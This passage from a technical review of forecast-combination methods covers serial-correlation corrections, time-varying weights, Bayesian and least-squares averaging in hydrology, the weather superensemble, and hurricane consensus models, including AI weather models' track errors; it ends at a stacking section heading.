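Adeli Sadabad, Hesamzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Driver Identification and PCA-Augmented Selection—Shrinkage Framework for Nordic System Price Forecasting*, apply principal components to past prices and market data, before any forecast exists. Their data cover 3,439 days of hourly prices, and they choose K by how well the resulting models forecast instead of looking for an elbow. They then select a subset of the forecasts and combine it with shrunken weights. The combination beat its individual models and several established combination methods, but this isn't evidence for summarising forecasts with principal components, because no step regresses the outcome on components of the forecasts. They also cite a 2014 comparison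 by Nowotarski and others that found plain least squares unsuitable for combining day-ahead price forecasts, while equal weights worked well if no single forecast dominated.

Principal components beat least squares when there are many forecasts relative to the length of the record, because they leave far fewer coefficients to fit. Having fewer coefficients is not enough by itself to beat the equal-weight average. In the electricity studies, where principal components did beat it, one type of forecast was heavily over-represented, there were thousands of hourly prices for estimating a handful of slopes, and the method started from the average and only adjusted it. The 49 forecasts of US economic series also included many similar ones, but the regression had to estimate the level and scale from a much shorter record, and the average did better.

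## Errors that persist and weights that change over time

The penalty for fitting weights is about (m − 1)/T when the combined forecast's errors are independent from one period to the next and the optimal weights never change. Economic data often violate both conditions.

Errors show *serial correlation* when a forecast that was too low in one period will probably be too low in the next. This makes weights harder to estimate, because neighbouring periods partly repeat the same evidence. If the combined error and the difference between two forecasts each have a correlation of 0.5 with their own previous values, the variance of the fitted weight is about 1.7 times as large as with independent errors.

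### How free weights create serial correlation

Diebold (1988), in *Serial correlation and the combination of forecasts*, pointed out that the regression itself can make the combined forecast's errors persist. When the weights do not sum to one, part of the outcome enters the combined error. Most economic outcomes persist, so the combined error does too, even if each component forecast's errors are independent over time.

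For example, suppose two forecasts each equal the outcome plus independent noise. The outcome and each noise term have a variance of 100, and the outcome's correlation with its previous value is 0.9. Least squares with an intercept gives each forecast a weight of one third, so the combination reflects only two thirds of any departure from the outcome's mean. If the outcome stays 20 above its mean for several periods, the combined forecast is expected to be about 6.7 too low in each of them. The *autocorrelation* of the combined error, which is its correlation with its own previous value, is 0.3.

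Requiring the weights to sum to one removes the outcome from the error, which also removes the serial correlation. Zou and colleagues credit Diebold with recommending the restriction for this reason. In the example, however, it raises the MSE from 33 to 50. It works better to leave the weights free and add 0.3 of the last error to the next forecast, which lowers the MSE to 30. The restriction is more attractive when the record is short, because the fitted weights may then fail to sum to one only by chance.

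Restricting the weights to sum to one also cannot remove persistence that is already in the component errors. In the airline example, the equal-weight average meets this restriction, but its errors still have an autocorrelation of about 0.54.

### Adding half of the last error

Liu and Vasnev exploit this persistence with a simple correction:

$$\hat y^{\,\text{corrected}}_{t+1}=\hat y_{t+1}+\gamma e_t$$

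Here eₜ is the latest error of the uncorrected combination, and they suggest a correction factor γ of 0.5. In March 1953, the equal-weight average of the airline forecasts was 21 too low. Adding 10.5 to the April forecast reduces April's error from 20 to 9.5. In May, the correction makes the error larger, from −3 to −13. Over the year, it lowers the MSE by 31%, from 150 to 103. Averaging the two forecasts had lowered the MSE by only 20%, from the better forecast's 188 to 150.

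The choice of 0.5 matters little here, because the best factor in hindsight, 0.58, would lower the MSE only slightly further. But April alone accounts for more than half of the net improvement.

If the combined error has a constant variance V and autocorrelation ρ, the corrected forecast has an error variance of

$$V(1+\gamma^2-2\gamma\rho)$$

The best factor is ρ. A factor of 0.5 lowers the variance by 25% when ρ is 0.5, leaves it unchanged when ρ is 0.25, and raises it by 25% when the errors are independent. An older method, *intercept correction*, usually adds the whole of the last error, on the assumption that it reflects a shift in the level of the series. With stable errors, that helps only if ρ exceeds 0.5.

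### Fitting the weights and the correction together

A forecaster can also estimate the weights and the factor in one regression:

$$y_t-\gamma y_{t-1}=\sum_i w_i\,(f_{it}-\gamma f_{i,t-1})+\xi_t$$

The weights sum to one, and ξₜ is the part of the error that cannot be predicted from the previous error. For any γ, the forecaster can estimate the weights by ordinary least squares on the transformed outcomes and forecasts. The forecaster tries a range of values for γ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. This method is a form of *generalised least squares*, which uses the record more efficiently than ordinary least squares when errors persist.

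Liu and Vasnev tested this correction for persistent errors on six forecasters of US unemployment, using data from 2000 to 2019 and evaluating forecasts from 2006 onwards. With the MSE of the equal-weight average set to 1, weights fitted by ordinary least squares had an MSE of 1.03. Adding half of the last error lowered the MSE to 0.51 for the equal-weight average and to about 0.58 for the fitted weights. Fitting the weights and the correction jointly gave 0.53, which was better than fitting the weights first and correcting afterwards, but slightly worse than equal weights with a fixed factor of 0.5. Correcting each forecaster separately before averaging raised the MSE by 21%, probably because it requires many more estimates.

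### How well the correction works on survey forecasts

They also corrected the average of all the forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table shows the root mean squared error of the corrected average one quarter ahead, with a factor of 0.5, relative to that of the uncorrected average. The inflation data begin in 1981.

| Period | Unemployment | GDP | Industrial production | Inflation |
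|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 to mid-2025 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| The same, without 2020–2022 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1969–1999 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 2000–2008 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 2010–2019 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 2022 to mid-2025 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

A ratio of 0.86 means a 26% lower MSE, close to what the formula predicts for an autocorrelation of 0.5. The gains for GDP and industrial production hold in every period, while inflation forecasts improve clearly only after 2022. For unemployment, the pandemic reverses the result because the correction carried half of each very large, one-off miss into the next forecast. Leaving out 2020–2022 is reasonable when studying normal times, but a forecaster in 2020 would have had to know when to switch the correction off.

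The timing of the data is a more serious limitation. When forecasters answer the survey, the statistics for the current quarter do not yet exist, so nobody can calculate the error that the table assumes is available. Liu and Vasnev tried two substitutes. One estimates the missing outcome from the survey's own forecast for the current quarter, and the other uses the last error that forecasters could actually have observed. Longer horizons cause a similar problem, because the latest usable error is further from the quarter being forecast. These are the ratios for the whole period without 2020–2022, again with a factor of 0.5:

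| Forecast and error used | Unemployment | GDP | Industrial production | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter ahead, latest error | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 2 quarters ahead | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 3 quarters ahead | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| 4 quarters ahead | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 1 quarter ahead, estimated error | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 1 quarter ahead, last published error | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.15 |

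When limited to information available at the time, the correction improves forecasts only for unemployment, and only when it uses the estimated error. A smaller correction factor avoids most of the damage but brings almost no improvement. The correction is therefore much more promising for series whose outcomes arrive before the next forecast is due, such as daily sales, than for quarterly economic surveys.

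### When the persistence changes

Liu and Vasnev simulated 120 periods in which the persistence of two forecasts' errors changes halfway through. The table shows the MSE after the change, relative to that of an uncorrected equal-weight average. The estimated factor uses all past errors, including those from before the change.

| Change in the autocorrelations of the two forecasts' errors | Factor of 0.5 | Estimated factor |
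|---|---|---|
| From 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| From 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| From 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

In the first case, the autocorrelation of the combined error falls from about 0.73 to 0.15, below the break-even value of 0.25. The estimated factor does worse than the fixed one because it adapts slowly. In the first twelve periods after the change, it raises the MSE by 35%.

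One way to limit this risk is to combine the corrected and uncorrected forecasts, weighting each by its recent accuracy. The electricity-load test in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* combined the published forecast with two corrected versions, one with a fixed correction and one that kept learning. Used alone, a corrected version could raise the MSE by as much as 102% in a zone where the original forecast was already accurate. The weighted combination lowered the MSE by anywhere from almost nothing to 57%, measured against the load figures it had learned from.

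### Letting the weights drift

The best weights can also change, for instance when a weather centre upgrades one of its models or a recession affects two economic models differently. Three main methods let fitted weights follow such changes.

A *rolling window* uses only the latest R periods and drops the oldest one each time a new outcome arrives. Abellan and Johnson, at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, use a 30-day window to combine two global weather models, weighting each by the inverse of its root mean squared error over that window.

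*Exponential discounting* keeps the whole record but multiplies the squared error from k periods ago by δᵏ, with δ slightly below one. With δ = 0.95, the estimation error and the average age of the data are the same as for a window of 39 periods. Ten periods after a sudden break, data from before the break still have 74% of the influence in the window but 60% under discounting. After 39 periods, the window contains no data from before the break, while under discounting those data still have 14% of the influence.

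Models with *time-varying coefficients* can let the weights follow a random walk, switch between regimes such as recession and expansion, or change smoothly over time. Chen and Maung (2020) use smooth change in *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data*. Around each date, they fit a regression that gives every weight a level and a slope, with less influence for more distant periods. They use cross-validation to choose the width of this neighbourhood, which works like the length of a rolling window.

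### How long a window to use

Estimating the weights over a longer window makes them less noisy but more out of date. Suppose the optimal combination of two forecasts has an MSE, V\*, of 75, and the difference between the forecasts has a variance, D, of 100. Suppose also that the optimal weight on the first forecast rises by 0.005 a month, or 0.6 over ten years.

A weight fitted on R months estimates the average optimal weight over that window, which is (R + 1)/2 months out of date. The expected loss is therefore

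$$\underbrace{D\left(0.005\times\frac{R+1}{2}\right)^2}_{\text{staleness}}+\underbrace{\frac{V^*}{R}}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

| Window in months | Loss from staleness | Loss from estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 120 | 9.2 | 0.6 | 9.8 |

The best window is about 39 months. Even with that window, the equal-weight average would do better whenever the current optimal weight is within 0.17 of one half. If the optimal weight were constant, the 120-month window would lose only 0.6, so drift makes fitted weights less competitive even when the forecaster uses the best window. Adding component forecasts increases the estimation error, so the best window becomes longer and reacts more slowly to changes in the optimal weights.

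### Do changing weights forecast better?

Chen and Maung combined four forecasts of US inflation, from two economic models, a time-series model and a survey. Their data run from 1981 to 2018, and the last three years form the test. These are the MSEs for three measures of consumer prices:

| Combination | All items | Without housing and shelter | Without food and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothly changing weights and intercept | 0.182 | 0.451 | 0.050 |
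| Fixed free weights and intercept | 0.186 | 0.929 | 0.048 |
| Fixed free weights, no intercept | 0.477 | 0.518 | 0.110 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.485 | 0.702 | 0.127 |

For the first and third measures, the intercept accounts for nearly all of the improvement over equal weights, and letting the coefficients change adds almost nothing. Changing coefficients help much more with prices excluding housing and shelter, where the fixed intercept made the forecasts worse. However, twelve test quarters are too few for firm conclusions.

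With 13 forecasts of US share returns, the same method did worse than the equal-weight average. It estimates a level and a slope for every weight, which doubles the number of coefficients and adds a lot of estimation error when there are so many forecasts. A version with a penalty that drops some forecasts had the lowest error, but the statistical evidence that it beat equal weights was borderline. In simulations where the true weights were constant, ordinary regression did slightly better than regression with changing weights.

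Some recent studies update the weights after each new error without fitting a regression. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, combine three forecasts of UK inflation, one based on past inflation, one on economic indicators and one on individual shop prices. Their *Fixed Share* algorithm moves weight towards forecasts with smaller recent errors, then redistributes a small part of it so that no weight gets too close to zero to recover. Before 2020, the combination was about as accurate as the forecast based on past inflation. In the volatile years that followed, the combination had a lower mean absolute error at all 24 monthly horizons, as weight moved towards the shop-price forecast. This is good evidence that changing weights can help after a large shock, but the benchmark was a single model, so equal weights might also have beaten it.

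Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, compare adaptive weights with equal weights, using neural-network forecasts of US GDP growth. The adaptive methods had substantially lower MSEs than both the equal-weight average and weights based on rolling MSEs. One of the two most successful, *Follow-the-Leader*, gives all the weight to the model with the smallest total loss so far. Old and recent errors count equally in that total, and the supporting theory assumes that each model's expected loss stays constant, so the result is better evidence for learning which models are good than for tracking weights that change over time. The equal-weight average was also at a disadvantage because the networks differed in their random starting values and settings, and nobody had screened out the poor ones beforehand.

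Gains over fixed weights can be much smaller. *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (2026) reports that performance-based weights gave only "incremental improvements over fixed-weight schemes" for oil prices from 2008 to early 2025, mostly in forecasts of how far prices might fall.

*Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (Lee and Seregina, 2022) lets the weights differ between regimes. The method separates the errors that all forecasters share from those specific to each one, and estimates how both change between regimes. Lee and Seregina report improvements over equal weights on the European Central Bank's survey. The method handles only breaks that have already happened, so a new break during the forecast period can still make the weights wrong.

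## Long and short records: river flow, weather and climate

Eight years of daily river-flow forecasts give about 3,000 training periods, while twenty years of seasonal forecasts for one time of year give only twenty. With eight or nine models, that is several hundred periods per weight for river flow and about two for seasonal forecasts, so the same regression can succeed for the first and fail for the second. The simple baseline is the least-squares combination in hydrology and the equal-weight average in weather and climate.

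### The methods hydrologists compare with least squares

*Bayesian model averaging* usually combines whole probability distributions. Each component forecast becomes the centre of a normal distribution, and the combined distribution is a *mixture* of these:

$$g_t(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,N(y;\,f_{it},\,\sigma_i^2)$$

Here N is the normal density with mean fᵢₜ and variance σᵢ². The forecaster chooses the weights and variances that maximise the *likelihood*, which is the product of the combined densities at the actual outcomes in the training record. No formula gives these values, so a computer has to search for them. The weights must sum to one and be non-negative, so that the combined density is never negative. The mean of the mixture, Σwᵢfᵢₜ, is the point forecast.

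In this mixture model, each outcome comes from a distribution around one of the forecasts, and each forecast's weight is the probability that the outcome comes from its distribution. Least squares instead treats the outcome as a weighted sum of all the forecasts plus noise. For the retailer's four months, with the same variance around both forecasts, the mixture gives A and B half the weight each and a variance of about 3.7. If A is 110 and B is 114, the point forecast is 112, the same as the equal-weight average. The variance of the whole mixture is about 7.7, because each forecast is 2 away from 112, which adds 2², or 4. Weights that describe the distribution of outcomes well may not minimise the squared error of the point forecast.

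A linear version of Bayesian averaging starts from the regression itself. If the combined errors are independent and normal with variance σ², the likelihood of a set of weights is

$$(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-T/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{SSE}(\mathbf w)}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the prior. A *flat* prior treats all weights alike, so the most probable weights are those with the highest likelihood. These weights minimize the sum of squared errors for any σ², so the result is exactly least squares. Ridge regression approaches the same result as its prior widens and the penalty shrinks to zero.

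*Information-criterion weights* start from a score for each model, Iᵢ, equal to minus twice its log-likelihood plus a penalty for its pᵢ parameters. The penalty is 2pᵢ for the Akaike criterion and pᵢ ln T for the Bayesian one. Each model's weight is proportional to exp(−Iᵢ/2). With normal errors, and leaving the penalties aside, the ratio of two weights is

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j}=\left(\frac{\text{MSE}_j}{\text{MSE}_i}\right)^{T/2}$$

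This method is the Stock and Watson family with the power k set to half the length of the record. If one model's MSE is 1% higher than another's, the better model gets 1.16 times as much weight after 30 periods and about three million times as much after 3,000. On long records, the method therefore selects a single model, even when a combination would be more accurate.

*Mallows averaging* adds a charge for complexity to the squared error:

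$$C(\mathbf w)=\text{SSE}(\mathbf w)+2S^2\sum_i w_i p_i$$

where S² is an estimate of the noise variance. Without restrictions on the weights, setting the slope to zero gives F′F**w** = F′**y** − S²**p**, which is the least-squares equation with one extra term. F′F grows with the length of the record while the extra term does not, so the two methods converge. The charge also has an odd side effect when weights can be negative, since a negative weight on a complex model lowers the total.

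### The Leaf River and a field in New Zealand

In 2010 Diks and Vrugt compared these methods on 36 years of daily flow in the Leaf River in Mississippi. Their eight models had 3 to 13 parameters each. They used the first 3,000 days for fitting and the remaining 28 years for testing. They also combined seven models of soil-water pressure at a site in New Zealand, with 6,769 hourly observations for fitting and 2,301 for testing. Before combining the forecasts, they corrected each one with its own intercept and slope. The table gives the RMSE in the test periods.

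| Method | Weights | River flow | Soil-water pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | Fixed | 26.38 | 0.115 |
| Inverse-variance weights | Non-negative, sum to one | 24.72 | 0.110 |
| Bayesian mixture | Non-negative, sum to one | 21.89 | 0.104 |
| Mallows | Non-negative, sum to one | 21.88 | 0.106 |
| Information criteria (either) | Non-negative, sum to one | 21.73 | 0.107 |
| Linear Bayesian | Non-negative, sum to one | 21.62 | 0.106 |
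| Mallows | Free | 21.43 | 0.103 |
| Linear Bayesian | Free | 21.41 | 0.103 |
| Least squares | Free | 21.38 | 0.103 |
| Best single model | None | 21.73 | 0.107 |
| Best weights in hindsight | Free | 20.29 | 0.058 |

The three methods with free weights did best in both cases, and their results were nearly identical, as expected from the algebra. The small differences between least squares and its Bayesian counterpart come from the random search used to find the Bayesian weights. Least squares needs no search, which is a large practical advantage. Both information criteria put all the weight on one model.

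For river flow, the equal-weight average had a 52% higher MSE than least squares. Most of this gap comes from poor models. The eight models' RMSEs ranged from 21.73 to 49.00, and the best model alone came within about 3% of least squares' MSE. Nobody had screened the models, so this was a weak version of equal weighting. Averaging only the two or three best might have closed much of the gap.

Diks and Vrugt also concluded that the weights should be allowed to be negative. In the river flow data, least squares gave one model a weight of −0.24, and all eight fitted weights had the same signs as the best weights in hindsight. But least squares lowered the MSE by only about 2% compared with the linear Bayesian method restricted to non-negative weights. On shorter training records, no method was consistently best, although the equal-weight average and inverse-variance weights did poorly at every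 length.

The river record has 375 days for each weight, so the best-case estimation penalty is only 0.3%. But the actual MSE of least squares was 11% above that of the best weights in hindsight. The 3,000 days contain far less information than 3,000 independent periods would, because errors persist and a few floods dominate the squared error. The best weights may also have changed between the two periods. In addition, Diks and Vrugt fitted the weights on the same days they had used to tune the models, so the models looked more accurate there than they would on new data.

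The soil-water case has 967 hours of data per weight, yet its least-squares MSE was about three times that of the best weights in hindsight. Several of the fitted weights had the wrong sign. Hourly readings add rows to the regression much faster than they add new wet and dry spells. The fitting record covers only about 280 days and the test record 96, so the two may have had quite different weather.

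### From one river to hundreds

Results from one catchment, the area that drains into a river, are weak evidence about another. Arsenault and colleagues (2015), in *A comparative analysis of 9 multi-model averaging approaches in hydrological continuous streamflow simulation*, repeated the comparison on 429 catchments. They tuned each of four models to three measures of accuracy, which gave twelve simulations per catchment. They then fitted nine kinds of weights for combining the simulations and applied them to a separate validation period.

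Four methods outperformed the individual simulations: three versions of the Granger–Ramanathan regression and a direct numerical search for the best weights. Their combinations beat the best single simulation in 76% of cases. Arsenault and colleagues recommended the regression with free weights and an intercept as the best compromise between accuracy, speed and simplicity. It was about as accurate as Bayesian model averaging, more robust, and much quicker to compute. The best combinations used at least one version of each of the four models but never all twelve simulations, which suggests that different models contributed more than repeated tunings of the same one.

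Estimating these weights requires a flow record for the river in question. Hydrologists in Québec treated 267 catchments as ungauged and borrowed weights from similar catchments nearby. With borrowed weights, no combination was significantly better than the best single model. A long record from another river makes the weights precise, but they may still be wrong for the ungauged river.

Thébault, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing multi-model mosaic and multi-model combination methods to simulate streamflow*, used a much larger set of models, 78 in all, on 544 US catchments. They tuned the models and chose the combinations on 1989–1998, then tested them on 1999–2009. Their fixed-weight combinations were equal-weight averages, chosen from all 79,079 possible pairs and triples of models. They did not test least squares. The table gives median scores; a perfect score is 1.

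| Method | Median test score |
|---|---|
| One model for all catchments | 0.68 |
| Fewest models statistically equivalent to the best | 0.69 |
| Best model for each catchment | 0.70 |
| One average of two or three models for all catchments | 0.70 |
| A separate average of two or three models for each catchment | 0.72 |
| Weights that change daily | 0.70 |

A single model, chosen from 78 for its record across hundreds of catchments, performed nearly as well as every combination. Combining up to 19 models with weights set each day, based on how each model had done in similar past conditions, did no better than using one fixed average everywhere. All 78 models were the same general type and used the same weather data, which limited the benefit of combining them.

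This result does not contradict the Leaf River comparison. Careful selection had already removed the poor models that damage a full equal-weight average. The score was also different. It averages the *Kling–Gupta efficiency* of the flows and of their reciprocals, so low flows count as well as floods. The Kling–Gupta efficiency is

$$1-\sqrt{(r-1)^2+(\alpha-1)^2+(\beta-1)^2}$$

where r is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, α the ratio of their standard deviations and β the ratio of their means. On its training record, least squares with an intercept always has β = 1 and α = r, because it damps the forecast to minimise squared error. With a correlation of 0.9, its efficiency is therefore 0.86, while a simulation with the same correlation and no damping would score 0.90. A hydrologist who cares about this score has a reason to avoid least squares even on a long record.

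### Seven million coefficients for the weather

Krishnamurti and co-workers at Florida State University introduced a regression-based combination of weather models in 1999 and called it the *superensemble*. Krishnamurti, Vijaya Kumar and colleagues, in *Superensemble Forecasts for Weather and Climate*, write it in terms of departures from the averages over the training record:

$$\hat y_t=\bar y+\sum_i w_i\,(f_{it}-\bar f_i)$$

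This is the least-squares combination with an intercept, fitted separately for every variable, level of the atmosphere and point on the map. That takes close to 7 million coefficients. A later survey, *A review of multimodel superensemble forecasting for weather, seasonal climate, and hurricanes*, puts the number as high as 10 million.

The total number of weights is large, but each regression has its own outcomes. With seven models and about four months of daily forecasts, there are 17 days per weight, and the best-case penalty is about 7%. That penalty is higher than is typical for the Leaf River but lower than is typical in quarterly economics. Fitting separately at each point also lets the weights reflect local strengths, such as a model's accuracy in mountains.

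In forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern, the superensemble beat both the equal-weight average and the best model. These are the global anomaly correlations for 20 August to 17 September 2000:

| Days ahead | Superensemble | Equal-weight average | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
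| 6 | 0.799 | 0.756 | 0.713 |

The test covers only four weeks, but the group reports wind forecasts that were better than the average in every month from 1998 onwards, and rainfall skill 40% to 120% above that of the best global models.

Part of the superensemble's advantage comes from poor models in the equal-weight average. For winds three days ahead in August 1998, Krishnamurti and colleagues added models in order of decreasing skill. The error of the equal-weight average rose after the third model, while the superensemble's error hardly changed between four and seven models. They also found that one model was enough to get half of the total improvement, because regressing the outcome on a single forecast corrects its level and scale. The seven separate weights therefore account for only part of the improvement. A stricter test would have compared the superensemble with an average of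 the three best models, corrected by one intercept and one slope.

### The dispute over seasonal forecasts

In 2002, Kharin and Zwiers compared three ways of combining seasonal-scale simulations from ten climate models: the plain average, a regression on the average, and the superensemble, which gives each model its own weight. The plain average did best in the tropics, and the regression on the average did best elsewhere. The superensemble was worse than both, and Kharin and Zwiers concluded that the sample was too small to estimate so many weights reliably.

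The pattern is consistent with a slope's ability to damp forecasts towards the long-run average. Seasonal forecasts usually have less skill outside the tropics, so damping them removes a good deal of noise, and one slope is enough to do this. In the tropics the models have more skill and less damping is necessary, so even one slope may add more error than it removes.

Yun and colleagues, from the superensemble group, argued in 2003 that Kharin and Zwiers's regression had gone wrong because Kharin and Zwiers removed the seasonal means after fitting the coefficients instead of before. The order can matter if one regression pools several seasons, or if it has no intercept, so the weights must also match the overall level. It does not affect the weights when a regression with an intercept is fitted to a single season. The objection also does not address the shortage of data.

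The group's seasonal results are harder to interpret than its daily ones. In *Tropical Seasonal Precipitation Forecasts Using Multi-Model Superensemble Technique*, Yun and Krishnamurti combined six models of monthly tropical rainfall and tested them on 1987 and 1988. The average of the bias-corrected models had an RMSE of about 2.5 mm a day, and their best regression lowered this by about 0.5 mm a day. That regression used singular value decomposition, a way of solving the equations that can leave out directions in which the models hardly differ, much as principal components regression does.

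However, Yun and Krishnamurti also report that multimodel seasonal forecasts generally had less skill than *climatology*, which predicts the long-run average. This makes the bias-corrected average easy to beat. If the models have almost no skill, least squares gives them weights near zero, and the superensemble forecast is close to climatology. It then beats the average without identifying which model is better. Krishnamurti and colleagues place the seasonal superensemble's skill only slightly above that of climatology.

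In 2005, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues reached a conclusion close to that of Kharin and Zwiers. They combined seasonal forecasts from the European DEMETER project, which also supplied most of the models in the later Pacific temperature experiment. They attributed the small benefit of unequal weights partly to the small samples.

The next table sets these cases beside two from earlier sections. "Average" means the equal-weight average, with or without bias correction.

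| Forecasts | Fitting record | Models | Periods per weight | Did least squares beat the average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil-water pressure | 6,769 hours | 7 | 967 | Yes |
| Leaf River flow | 3,000 days | 8 | 375 | Yes |
| Daily weather | About 120 days | 7 | 17 | Yes |
| Monthly tropical rainfall | About 96 months | 6 | 16 | Yes, but the average was poor |
| US GNP | 20 quarters | 4 | 5 | In two of eight series |
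| Pacific sea temperature | 18 years | 9 | 2 | No |

The ordering is clear, but it does not establish a threshold. Seventeen periods per weight would be too few if the models were equally good, but the daily weather models were far from equal. Rainfall is also correlated from month to month, so 16 months per weight provide less information than 16 independent observations would.

Some climate forecasters avoid the joint regression. IRI, a climate research institute at Columbia University, describes regressing the outcome on each model separately and then averaging the results. This method estimates only one slope at a time and never gives a negative weight to a model with positive skill, but it damps the forecasts too much. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1, and each of four forecasts equals the outcome plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The separate regressions halve each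 forecast's departure from the mean, and their average has an MSE of 0.31. The plain average of the forecasts has an MSE of 0.25. A single regression on that average lowers the MSE to 0.20. Its slope is 0.8 rather than 0.5 because averaging has already removed most of the noise.

### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center provides a continuing comparison of fitted and equal weights. Its forecasters use both a *simple consensus*, which gives several models equal weight, and a *corrected consensus*, which weights models by past performance and is meant to remove their biases. The two main corrected versions are HCCA, developed under the US Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program, and the Florida State Super Ensemble.

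*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. The table shows the average distance, in nautical miles, between the storm's forecast and actual positions. Every method in a column forecast the same cases. "DeepMind" is the average of a set of forecasts from Google DeepMind's AI model.

| Method | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Pacific, 1 day | Pacific, 3 days | Pacific, 5 days |
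|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple consensus | 36.2 | 98.8 | 189.7 | 26.8 | 64.7 | 128.3 |
| HCCA | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 26.3 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| Florida State | 35.0 | 95.7 | 229.3 | 26.9 | 56.7 | 128.6 |
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, HCCA's errors were 11% to 15% smaller than those of the simple consensus at every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, they ranged from slightly larger at 12 hours to about 11% smaller at three and four days. For storm intensity, HCCA's errors were within 5% of those of the simple intensity consensus in the Atlantic and 1% to 16% smaller in the Pacific.

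Cangialosi and colleagues found that the simple consensus and both corrected versions had similar track skill in the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, with the simple one slightly ahead at longer lead times. A good season for HCCA is therefore not enough to show that it is more accurate than the simple consensus. The methods also use different sets of models, so a difference in accuracy cannot be attributed to the weights alone.

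There is less data for fitting weights at long lead times, because many storms do not last five days. With six models, a season like the Atlantic's in 2025 provides 28 one-day forecasts per weight but only 10 five-day forecasts. Successive forecasts for one storm, issued six hours apart, also tend to share errors. This may help explain why the Florida State method did slightly better than the simple consensus one day ahead but 21% worse five days ahead, although such a result could occur by chance in one season.

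The five Atlantic seasons before 2025 had 531 five-day forecasts, or 88 per weight for six models, but older forecasts are less relevant because weather centres change their models. Cangialosi, in *What the Models Do and What they Don’t Do*, names these changes as one reason why the best model for forecasting track often varies from season to season. *The Hurricane Track Fit Consensus Model for Improving Hurricane Forecasting* (2022) takes an approach close to HCCA's but fits a separate combination for each forecast hour. This can correct a bias that develops during the forecast, but each fit has only that hour's cases.

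### What AI weather models changed

The Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. Three days ahead, the track errors of DeepMind's model were 33% smaller than those of the simple consensus in the Atlantic and 30% smaller in the Pacific. The official forecasters and HCCA did better than DeepMind's model at five days in the Atlantic.

A forecaster can add a new model of this quality to an equal-weight average immediately, but it gets no more weight than the other members. In 2026, the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* listed DeepMind as one of six members of the simple track consensus but did not include it in the list for HCCA. A regression could in principle give the new model most of the weight, but only once there are enough past forecasts from a version still in use.

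A rough calculation shows how much accuracy equal weighting can lose here. If the three-day Atlantic errors of 2025 are treated as proportional to RMSEs, and the errors of DeepMind and the old consensus have a correlation of 0.6, giving DeepMind one sixth of the weight would lower the consensus error from 99 to about 89 nautical miles. The optimal weight on DeepMind would be 0.92, with an error of about 66, about the same as using DeepMind alone. If the correlation were above 0.67, the optimal weight on the old consensus would be negative. But forecasters did not know before the season that the new model would do so well.

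The advantage has lasted into a second season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model, and its five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecasts'. For intensity, HCCA did better than both DeepMind and the official forecasts, even though DeepMind was not among its listed members.

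Intensity forecasts from another AI model show why bias correction still matters. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but greatly underestimated storm strength, with larger errors than a simple forecast from climatology. Including it in an equal-weight average would have lowered every intensity forecast. In August 2026, the centre added a correction to the model's single main forecast. According to Local 10, the correction cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 season, but the centre had not yet extended it to the sets of forecasts that hurricane forecasters rely on more.

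## Stacking and machine-learned combination

The US National Hurricane Center's archive holds forecasts made before the outcomes were known, so it is a fair record for fitting weights. A retailer that has just built ten models has no such archive, but it can create one by *stacking*. It fits each model on part of its data, records the model's forecasts for the part it held back, and trains a second model to combine those held-out forecasts. If the second model is a linear regression fitted by least squares, stacking is least-squares combination trained on held-out forecasts.

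Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, trace stacking to Wolpert (1992) and Breiman (1996), and describe a version for time-ordered data. Suppose the retailer has ten years of monthly sales data and wants to forecast a year ahead. It fits every model on the first five years and forecasts the sixth, then fits them on the first six and forecasts the seventh, and so on. After five rounds it has 60 months of held-out forecasts to use in fitting the weights.

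### Why the forecasts must be held out

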